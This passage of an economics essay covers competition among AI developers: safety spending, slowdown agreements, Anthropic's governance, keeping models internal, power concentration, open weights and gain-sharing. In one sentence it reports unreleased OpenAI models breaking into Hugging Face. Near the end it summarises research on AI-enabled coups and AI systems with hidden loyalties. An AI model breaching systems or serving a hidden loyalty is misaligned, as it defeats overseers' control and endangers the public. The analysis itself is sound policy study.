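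Bennett and colleagues consider it very unlikely that some of those extra passes reflect cleaner cars. The effect was larger for cars whose results were easiest to manipulate. Unlike AI developers, the garages had limited freedom to compete on price, so leniency was one of the few ways to win business.

Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research by Chopra and Hu in which carmakers missed emissions limits when meeting them would cost a lot relative to the profit on a car, or when customers cared about the power they would lose. The effect of profit supports the argument that thin margins would lead AI developers to cut safety. The effect of customers' preferences suggests that high margins would not be enough to protect safety if precautions made the product less attractive.

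Bennett and colleagues also cite studies in which competition improved quality that customers could notice, such as well-stocked supermarkets and punctual delivery. AI developers are therefore likely to compete hard to make their agents reliable. Customers will put less pressure on them to prevent harm to strangers, or harm that would appear only years later.

### What developers spend on safety

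Outsiders know little about how much developers spend on preventing such harm. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) reports that, according to its 2026 accounts, one frontier developer devoted at least 73 percent of its compute spending to uses other than serving paying customers. That share includes both research that makes models more capable and research that makes them safer. Even a separate figure for safety would be hard to interpret, because some work, such as teaching a model to follow instructions, makes the model both easier to control and easier to sell.

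In 2023, OpenAI made an unusually specific pledge to devote 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to keeping superintelligent AI under control. The pledge didn't cover compute secured later, so it became a smaller share of the total as the company grew. If OpenAI's compute increased tenfold, the pledged amount would be only 2 percent of the new total.

A group of researchers led by Yoshua Bengio asked in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. SemiAnalysis's estimates imply that Anthropic spends 44 percent of its revenue on compute that does not serve customers, or about $7.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A third of that is $2.5 billion. If Anthropic had spent this amount on extra compute for safety and ethical use, its operating loss for the quarter would have grown from about $0.6 billion to about $3.1 billion.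 If it had instead taken the compute from research on more capable models, it would have risked falling behind.

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's share-sale filing plays down both the dangers of AI and the company's willingness to pay for safety. One would expect that from a document that has to attract investors, so it is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do. It is more informative that Anthropic accepts evaluators working inside the company but will not slow down unless the whole industry does.

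### Agreements to slow down

Amodei called in September 2026 for slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, soon expressed support. Gan's example suggests why Anthropic wants other developers to slow down too. If one of three developers cut its research to the level that would be best for all of them, the other two would reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 percent of compute. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 57 percent, compared with 6 percent if all three did the same.

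According to Gan, five AI developers and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. They promised internal controls, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and does not limit how fast anyone develops AI, so it does not reduce the reward for coming first.

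On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). They proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to set the limits. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's own figures and offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. His objection matters most if leading is very profitable, because a developer could then obey the limit on paper and still get ahead through kinds of training that barely affect perplexity.

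Competitors who agree to slow down also risk breaking antitrust law. Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver that would let developers discuss safety, while Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one. The Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports that chatbot subscribers sued the four companies on September 18, claiming that the companies' leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement.

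Public statements of support are weak evidence of an agreement, but customers have a reason to be suspicious. In the earlier example of market entry, seven developers each spent $50 billion a year on research and training. If they all agreed to halve that spending and kept their prices the same, together they would save $175 billion a year, and customers would wait longer for better models. The developers would save just as much if their concern for safety were sincere.

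A slowdown could also benefit customers in the short run, because developers could shift chips from research to serving customers, which would tend to lower prices. Gan suggests treating agreements on the pace of research and safety standards differently from agreements on prices or output. US Justice Department guidance already allows for weighing the benefits and harms of qualifying joint research and standard-setting, though this is not a general exemption. An agreement would be easier to defend if it left each developer free to set its own prices and output.

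### Anthropic's protection from its shareholders

A developer might spend more on safety than its own profits justify if its shareholders could not stop it. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance a stated public purpose against its shareholders' financial interests. This allows its directors to put safety first, but the public cannot make them do so, because under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty to balance these interests.

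Voting control provides the stronger protection. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, that generally has the authority to choose a majority of the board. The company's seven founders will control a special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on other matters put to shareholders. An investor who buys shares on the stock market therefore can't replace the board to get higher profits.

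But the trust can lose control. In 2023, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). In June, Fortune (2026) called this power a "kill switch". Mowshowitz reads the October filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. This makes outside investors less of a threat, but leaves much to the judgment of people who own shares themselves.

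OpenAI is also a public benefit corporation controlled by a mission-based body. Fortune quotes an observer who would not be surprised if OpenAI asked state attorneys general to modify their October 2025 agreement should this structure make it hard to sell shares. Investors can influence a company before they own any of it, by refusing to pay the price it wants.

Voting rights also don't stop customers from leaving. If Anthropic lost customers to OpenAI because of a slower release schedule, its trustees and founders would have to find the money for its $895 billion of commitments elsewhere or try to renegotiate the contracts.

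### Liability, subsidies and common standards

Liability would make developers count some of the harm they do to others. If a developer had to pay for an accident that did $50 billion of damage, cutting the chance of the accident by one percentage point would save it another $500 million on average. Liability works poorly when the damage exceeds what the company can pay. A company with only $10 billion would go bankrupt whether it owed $20 billion or $10 trillion, so the larger debt gives it no additional reason to be careful.

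Compulsory insurance could give even developers with thin margins some reason to invest in safety. If every developer had to insure against $500 billion of damage, cutting the risk of that damage by one percentage point would save the insurer $5 billion in expected claims. An insurer that could measure the improvement would charge the developer less. But the improvement would be difficult to measure, and no private insurer could cover a $10 trillion disaster.

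Banking regulators have used a similar approach by requiring banks to risk more of their own capital. Hellmann and colleagues find that a bank with more capital at stake loses more if a gamble fails, but that holding the capital is expensive, which lowers the bank's future profits and gives it less reason to protect them. They show that a regulator can do better by also limiting the interest that banks pay depositors, because this keeps banks profitable. The equivalent for AI would be a minimum price. Customers would pay more, and developers, unable to undercut each other, would have to compete by releasing better models sooner.

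Subsidies can backfire too. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers who divide their compute between safety and performance. The odds of avoiding a disaster increase with compute spent on safety but fall as the model becomes more capable. If a developer doubles both kinds of spending, the odds are multiplied by

*2^(α − θβ)*

where *α* and *β* measure how well compute produces safety and performance, and *θ* measures how much harder a more capable model is to make safe. If *α* and *β* are both 0.5 and *θ* is 1.5, the odds get 16 percent worse. If *θ* is 0.5, they get 19 percent better. Cheap compute therefore makes identical competitors more dangerous when *θ* is above 1 and safer when it is below. Nobody knows which is true of the next generation of models, so it is hard to say whether the shortage of chips is making AI safer.

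Jensen and colleagues also find that a very large subsidy to one developer can make a disaster extremely unlikely, because the developer gets so far ahead that it can be careful without losing its lead. But a small subsidy may only intensify the race, and helping a developer that is slightly more cautious than its rivals often reduces safety. Paying a subsidy large enough to work would also come close to choosing a monopolist.

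Common standards deal most directly with the problem of thin margins. If every developer has to do the 10-cent test, they can all charge $3.10, and none loses customers by being careful. Standards can make it more expensive to enter the market, but they let developers pay for precautions without first earning large profits.

The standard's effect depends heavily on what it covers. In Gan's example, requiring developers to put 25 percent of their compute into safety research instead of 5 percent reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 54 percent. The benefit is limited partly because developers respond by putting more compute into making models more capable. Adding a common limit on capability research to the same requirement would reduce the chance to about 4 percent. Such a limit would need inspectors who could see how developers use their chips, and it would have to cover any foreign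 developer close enough to take the lead.

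## Who holds power if developers earn little or keep the copies for themselves

Competition can lower the price of AI labor only if developers sell it, as premise 6 assumes. A developer could instead use its AI workers to do its own research, trade on financial markets, or start businesses that compete with its customers.

### When keeping a model pays more than selling it

Some knowledge loses value as more people get it. *How the AI labs make profit maybe eventually* gives the example of trading. Suppose a model identifies an underpriced share. Each purchase pushes the price up toward what the share is worth, so traders who buy it reduce each other's profit. If a lone trader would make $100 million, Cournot's model gives two traders about $44 million each and ten traders about $3.3 million each. A developer that sold the model to ten trading firms could charge them at most $33 million in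 total. It could make $100 million by doing the trading itself, or nearly as much by selling to one firm exclusively.

Contract review is different, because a client saves just as much when other clients use the same model. Drug discovery is more like trading, since usually only the first company to patent a molecule can sell it.

Developers that compete to sell access can still keep models for their own use, and competition may encourage them to do so. If rivals push the price of a task down to its $3 running cost, a developer gives up no profit by using an instance itself. At the monopoly price of $31.50, a developer whose chips were all busy would give up $28.50 in profit on every task it did for itself.

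But a developer gains little from keeping a model to itself if customers can buy an equally good one elsewhere. If every law firm can have contracts reviewed for $3, a developer that opens its own law firm has no cost advantage. A developer therefore protects its profits by using the copies itself only if its model is better than those on sale, or if it has something else that rivals lack.

However, a short lead may be enough to bring lasting profits. If a developer has the best model for six months and finds a drug with it, the patent can last 20 years. The developer also keeps any trading profits it made before rivals caught up. Premise 5 could therefore be true of models even if the developer kept earning money from its lead long after the lead ended.

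Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* argues that a developer's best strategy depends on how far it leads its rivals. A developer far ahead should sell its model at a high markup, while tied developers should sell products built on their models. One with a narrow lead might do best to keep its newest model and build products that rivals can't yet match. The advice to sell when far ahead holds for contract review but not for trading, where a long lead makes secrecy more valuable.

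### Limits on using the copies

Compute used internally can't serve customers. SemiAnalysis estimates that Anthropic earns more than $60 million a year per megawatt of inference. At that rate, a 100-megawatt trading operation would have to make over $6 billion a year, after its other costs, to make up for the lost sales. That is possible in an industry with about $200 billion of yearly trading revenue, where the largest firms make as much as $50 billion. But Anthropic's sales are running at $68 billion a year, and to replace all of them it would need about a third of the industry's revenue.

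A developer could keep its best model and sell an older one, but customers might then buy a rival's newer model. According to Big Technology, withholding the best models would probably wreck developers' revenue from selling access, just as they are trying to attract shareholders. Rivals can also copy the strategy. If four developers used equally good models to trade, each would make $16 million from the underpriced share instead of $100 million.

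Other industries also need skills and equipment that can't be copied the way a model can. Ellis-Taitt reports in *AI Labs Are No Longer Just Selling Tools To Drug Developers* (2026) that Anthropic bought two drug start-ups in 2026, one for a reported $400 million in shares, and announced its own drug discovery efforts in October. OpenAI bought a platform for coordinating drug programs. One investor expects a leading AI developer to buy a whole pharmaceutical company in 2027.

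Anthropic has also built a laboratory for physical experiments, according to Geo News' *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps AI drug programme* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. Its head of life sciences, Eric Kauderer-Abrams, said the final test in biology would remain real lab work "for a while". Most drugs fail in clinical trials, and a company with a better model still has to run them. But Anthropic is a weak example of a company keeping copies for profit. It still sells Claude to drug companies, and Kauderer-Abrams said its own programs would cover diseases those companies don't find financially attractive.

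### Competing with customers

Developers have gone further in software. Cursor built its programming app largely on Anthropic's models, and Anthropic then launched a rival, Claude Code. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) reports that by March 2026, Cursor, Claude Code and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot together held more than 70 percent of the market, in roughly equal shares. When Anthropic released legal and financial tools in February 2026, shares in the information companies Thomson Reuters and RELX fell sharply.

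A developer that competes with its customers can also cut them off. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers from using Claude to build a competing product. In 2025 the company withdrew access from Windsurf, a programming start-up that OpenAI was about to buy, and later from OpenAI itself.

Brookings doubts that a developer's refusal to serve a competitor would work for long while other developers sell equally good models and Chinese open models are cheap. It would work better if all the leading developers did it and open models fell behind. US antitrust law might not help the refused competitor, because even a monopolist can often lawfully refuse to deal with a rival.

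Customers can gain when a developer enters their industry. Xu and colleagues model a merger between a developer and a company that adapts its model. The merged company no longer charges itself a fee, so it uses and improves the model more, but it is committed to that model even if a rival's would be cheaper to adapt. The merger benefits consumers and both companies when experience with one model is very valuable, but can leave all of them worse off when it isn't.

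### The debate over keeping future models internal

Developers may also keep models to themselves because they consider them dangerous. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe these models can be released safely. Some people want to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and others want to stop training new ones.

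Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it is also responsible for how it uses models itself. It said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could delay releases. Anthropic's point about internal models is hard to dispute, because unreleased OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face in July.

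Mills reports that some people favor a compromise in which companies keep their best models internal and offer outsiders products built with them, for work such as science and mathematics. Big Technology describes almost the same strategy for a developer with a narrow lead. A developer could therefore withhold a model for safety, profit or both, and outsiders would struggle to tell which. A shortage of chips is another possible reason. When Anthropic held back its Mythos model in April, Fortune (2026) quoted an observer who thought the company probably lacked the compute to serve it widely.

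OpenAI's Sam Altman has rejected hoarding the best models, telling an interviewer that "concentration of power with AI is a terrifying thing". He was stating an intention, and OpenAI could still decide to keep its best models for itself if selling access became unprofitable.

### Who gains income and who gains control

*Control* means being able to decide who can use AI and what they can do with it. Someone can have control without making the money. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) separates the two. The founders' special share and the trust's shares control the company but give no right to its profits. Another class of shares, held mostly by business partners, has a full right to profits and almost no votes.

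The same separation can occur across the whole economy.

| Outcome | Who gains most of the income | Who gains control |
|---|---|---|
| Competing developers, cheap compute | Businesses that use AI and their customers | Many developers, hosts and customers |
| Competing developers, scarce compute | Makers and owners of chips | Chip suppliers and the governments that regulate them |
| One developer far ahead | That developer | That developer and any government that can command it |
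| Locked-in customers | The supplier they can't leave | The same supplier |

A chip supplier with more orders than it can fill can influence which developers grow. Governments can do the same without earning anything. The US rule on overseas data centers, for example, brings in almost no revenue but may double the time between Moonshot's major releases.

A developer far ahead of its competitors might show little profit if it spent everything on research, and still have more power than any of them. That power could become political. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that people who seize power have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and that AI could replace the ones who refuse. They worry most about AI systems loyal to one leader, AI systems with hidden loyalties, and a few people having exclusive access to the most powerful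 systems.

A company that attempted a coup would depend on data centers that use as much electricity as a city, and a government could cut off their supply. That makes a coup by a company acting alone less likely than one in which a head of state uses the company's systems. The danger would increase if the systems already ran the army or the power grid.

Lock-in gives a supplier control over a smaller group, but this control could be hard to notice. Narayanan and Kapur point out that buyers often can't judge the quality of advice or writing even after paying for it, so they stay with a supplier they trust. If an agent's advice favored its developer's other products, a customer might never find out.

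### How a developer with no profit can have power

Suppose several developers sell AI labor at its running cost of $3 a task, and one of them does 10 billion tasks a year. That developer earns no profit, but the work passes through its computers, so it can see what its customers are doing unless its contracts or technology prevent it. It can also refuse certain customers or kinds of work, and it can shape the answers, as Anthropic did when it silently limited Claude's help with some AI research.

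Competition reduces these powers unevenly. A customer that one developer refuses can go to another, so the threat of refusal is also weak. Switching protects privacy much less, because the new developer can see the customer's work too. It also doesn't help if every developer follows the same rule, perhaps because a government requires it. A government could easily direct three or four developers with thin margins, and they might be unable to resist if it were also a large customer.

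### Workers without bargaining power

Workers can lose power even if neither developers nor governments abuse theirs. By threatening to strike, workers can win at most what it would cost their employer to do without them. If a model can do a $60 task for $3, that limit is $3 plus the cost of switching to the model. Competition among developers weakens workers' position, because a monopolist would charge the employer up to $59 for the same task. Workers gain as consumers from cheaper goods, and total wages even rise in Restrepo's model, but workers can no longer get much by withholding their work.

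Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, extend this reasoning to governments. They compare AI with oil in countries whose rulers live off it and need little from their citizens. A government that gets its revenue from taxing workers has reason to educate them and keep them healthy. They argue that states and companies that earn their money from AI will lose this incentive and stop investing in people. Power would then depend on land, capital, natural resources and control over AI. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an earlier essay that became part of the series, is mainly about society's weaker incentive to care about people at all, rather than inequality between rich and poor.

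This argument does not require developers to be profitable. If they earned nothing and chip owners earned a great deal, a government could fund itself by taxing chips.

The comparison with oil has a weakness. Norway was a democracy with strong institutions before it found oil, and it has spent much of the money on its citizens. People who lose their jobs can still vote, so much depends on how strong a country's institutions are before automation. But Norway still needs its citizens to work, and a country with fully automated production would not.

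Some commenters on *The Intelligence Curse* doubted the usual account of what oil does to countries. Another argued that AI able to automate the whole economy would already be dangerous enough to escape human control, so job losses are a secondary concern. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* agrees with the series about the problem but doubts that elections and parliaments can adapt, and proposes standing assemblies of citizens chosen by lot. Drago and Laine instead want to prevent catastrophes, spread AI's abilities so that individuals stay productive, and strengthen democratic institutions.

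### Do open models spread power?

Customers who run an open-weight model themselves are protected from all three of a developer's powers, because the developer can't see their work, cut them off, or change the model they have downloaded. On July 24, 2026, after Kimi K3 had shown how close open models were to the frontier, a large group of companies argued in an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), that open models strengthen competition and let organizations keep control of their data and of what they learn from using AI. They added that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure".

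Many of the signatories, such as Nvidia and Amazon, would profit from open models. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but it suggests that some of the power would go to companies that sell or rent out chips. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3 takes up 2.8 terabytes, so a customer needs at least ten of Nvidia's B300 chips just to hold it in memory. Renting ten at November's price of $7.19 an hour each costs about $630,000 a year. Households can't afford that, though a hospital chain can, so most people would still depend on someone else's machines.

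Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). In a statement on Anthropic's website, Amodei agreed that open models expand access, strengthen competition for some uses and give customers more control. He called open models without dangerous abilities "a public good". But he argued that developers can't easily monitor how people use an open model or keep its safeguards in place, and can never withdraw it. He was especially worried about biology, where an attacker might make a virus quickly while a defense took years.

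The signatories accepted that nobody can recall a released model, but replied that defenders need equally capable models to find weaknesses before attackers do. This is a good argument in cybersecurity, where a company can fix a software flaw within hours of finding it. It is much weaker in biology, because people remain vulnerable to a new virus even after it is identified.

Amodei wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The letter favors protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". Waiting for evidence of harm can be reasonable for a closed model, because the developer can still change or withdraw it, but an open model has to be tested before release. Critics quoted in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) warn that such scrutiny could amount to regulatory capture. That risk is smaller if the tests apply only to the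 most capable models and an independent body runs them.

### Sharing the gains

Proposals for sharing the gains from AI differ in whom they expect to earn the money. The Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, relies on AI developers earning it. A company that signed would promise to give away part of any extraordinary profits it later made. In one example from the proposal, the company would owe nothing on yearly profits up to 0.1 percent of world output, 1 percent of profits between 0.1 and 1 percent of output, and 20 percent of profits between 1 and 10 percent.

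World output is around $120 trillion, so a developer that made $2 trillion a year would owe about $171 billion under the clause. One that made $100 billion would owe nothing. At current results, OpenAI and Anthropic would also owe nothing, while Nvidia would owe about $2 billion a year if it had signed. The clause would work well if one developer pulled far ahead, even if that developer made its money from drugs or trading. It would raise almost nothing if competition passed the gains to customers, or if they went to chip suppliers that hadn't signed.

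A tax on compute works better when compute is scarce. In the earlier example with enough chips for 20 billion tasks, the price of a task was $40 and chip owners collected $37 of it as rent. A tax of $10 per task would raise $200 billion a year and leave the price at $40, because customers would still bid that much for the same number of tasks. With plentiful chips, the same tax would raise the price from $3 to $13, and customers would pay all of it and buy 10 billion fewer tasks. Even during a shortage, taxing new chips would discourage companies from building the factories that would end it.

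Land can't move abroad or shrink in response to a tax, so a land tax would be a safer source of revenue if AI made land much more valuable. A general tax on capital covers more of the possible winners, so governments don't have to guess whether chipmakers, drug companies or factory owners will earn the most. But capital can move to countries that tax it less.

Public ownership can provide income, control or both. A public fund that bought nonvoting shares in developers would share their profits but have no say in how they used their models, and it would receive little if they earned little. A public data center would give a government influence over who could use AI even if it never made a profit. It would also give that government some of the power to see, refuse and shape that people worry about companies having, so courts and independent auditors would need to restrain it.

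Portability rules raise no money. If developers would otherwise profit from lock-in, the rules leave that money with customers. A customer that can take its agent's memory to a rival can also reject a developer's new rules, so portability reduces both the developer's profit and its control. Brookings' *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* also proposes neutrality rules, which would stop developers from using customers' data to build copycat products. The EU already has similar rules for large digital platforms, but the European Commission recently decided not to extend them to generative AI.
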